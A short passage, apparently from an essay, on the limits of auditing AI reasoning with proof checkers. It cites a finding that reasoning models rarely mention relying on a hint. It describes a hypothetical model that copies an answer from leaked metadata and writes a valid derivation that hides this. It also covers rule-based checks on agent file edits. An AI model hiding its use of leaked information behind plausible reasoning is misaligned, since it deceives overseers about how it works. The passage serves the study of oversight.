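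Omissions are even harder to audit, because a proof checker can test only what the model wrote. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. If a model copies an answer from leaked metadata and then writes a valid derivation of it, every step will pass. The check will correctly show that the answer follows from the question, but it won't reveal that the model used the leak.

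Logic can still help check actions. If an agent may edit files only in certain folders, a program can compare each edit with that rule and block any that break it. This works regardless of what the agent writes in its trace, but it covers only the rules that someone has thought to write down.
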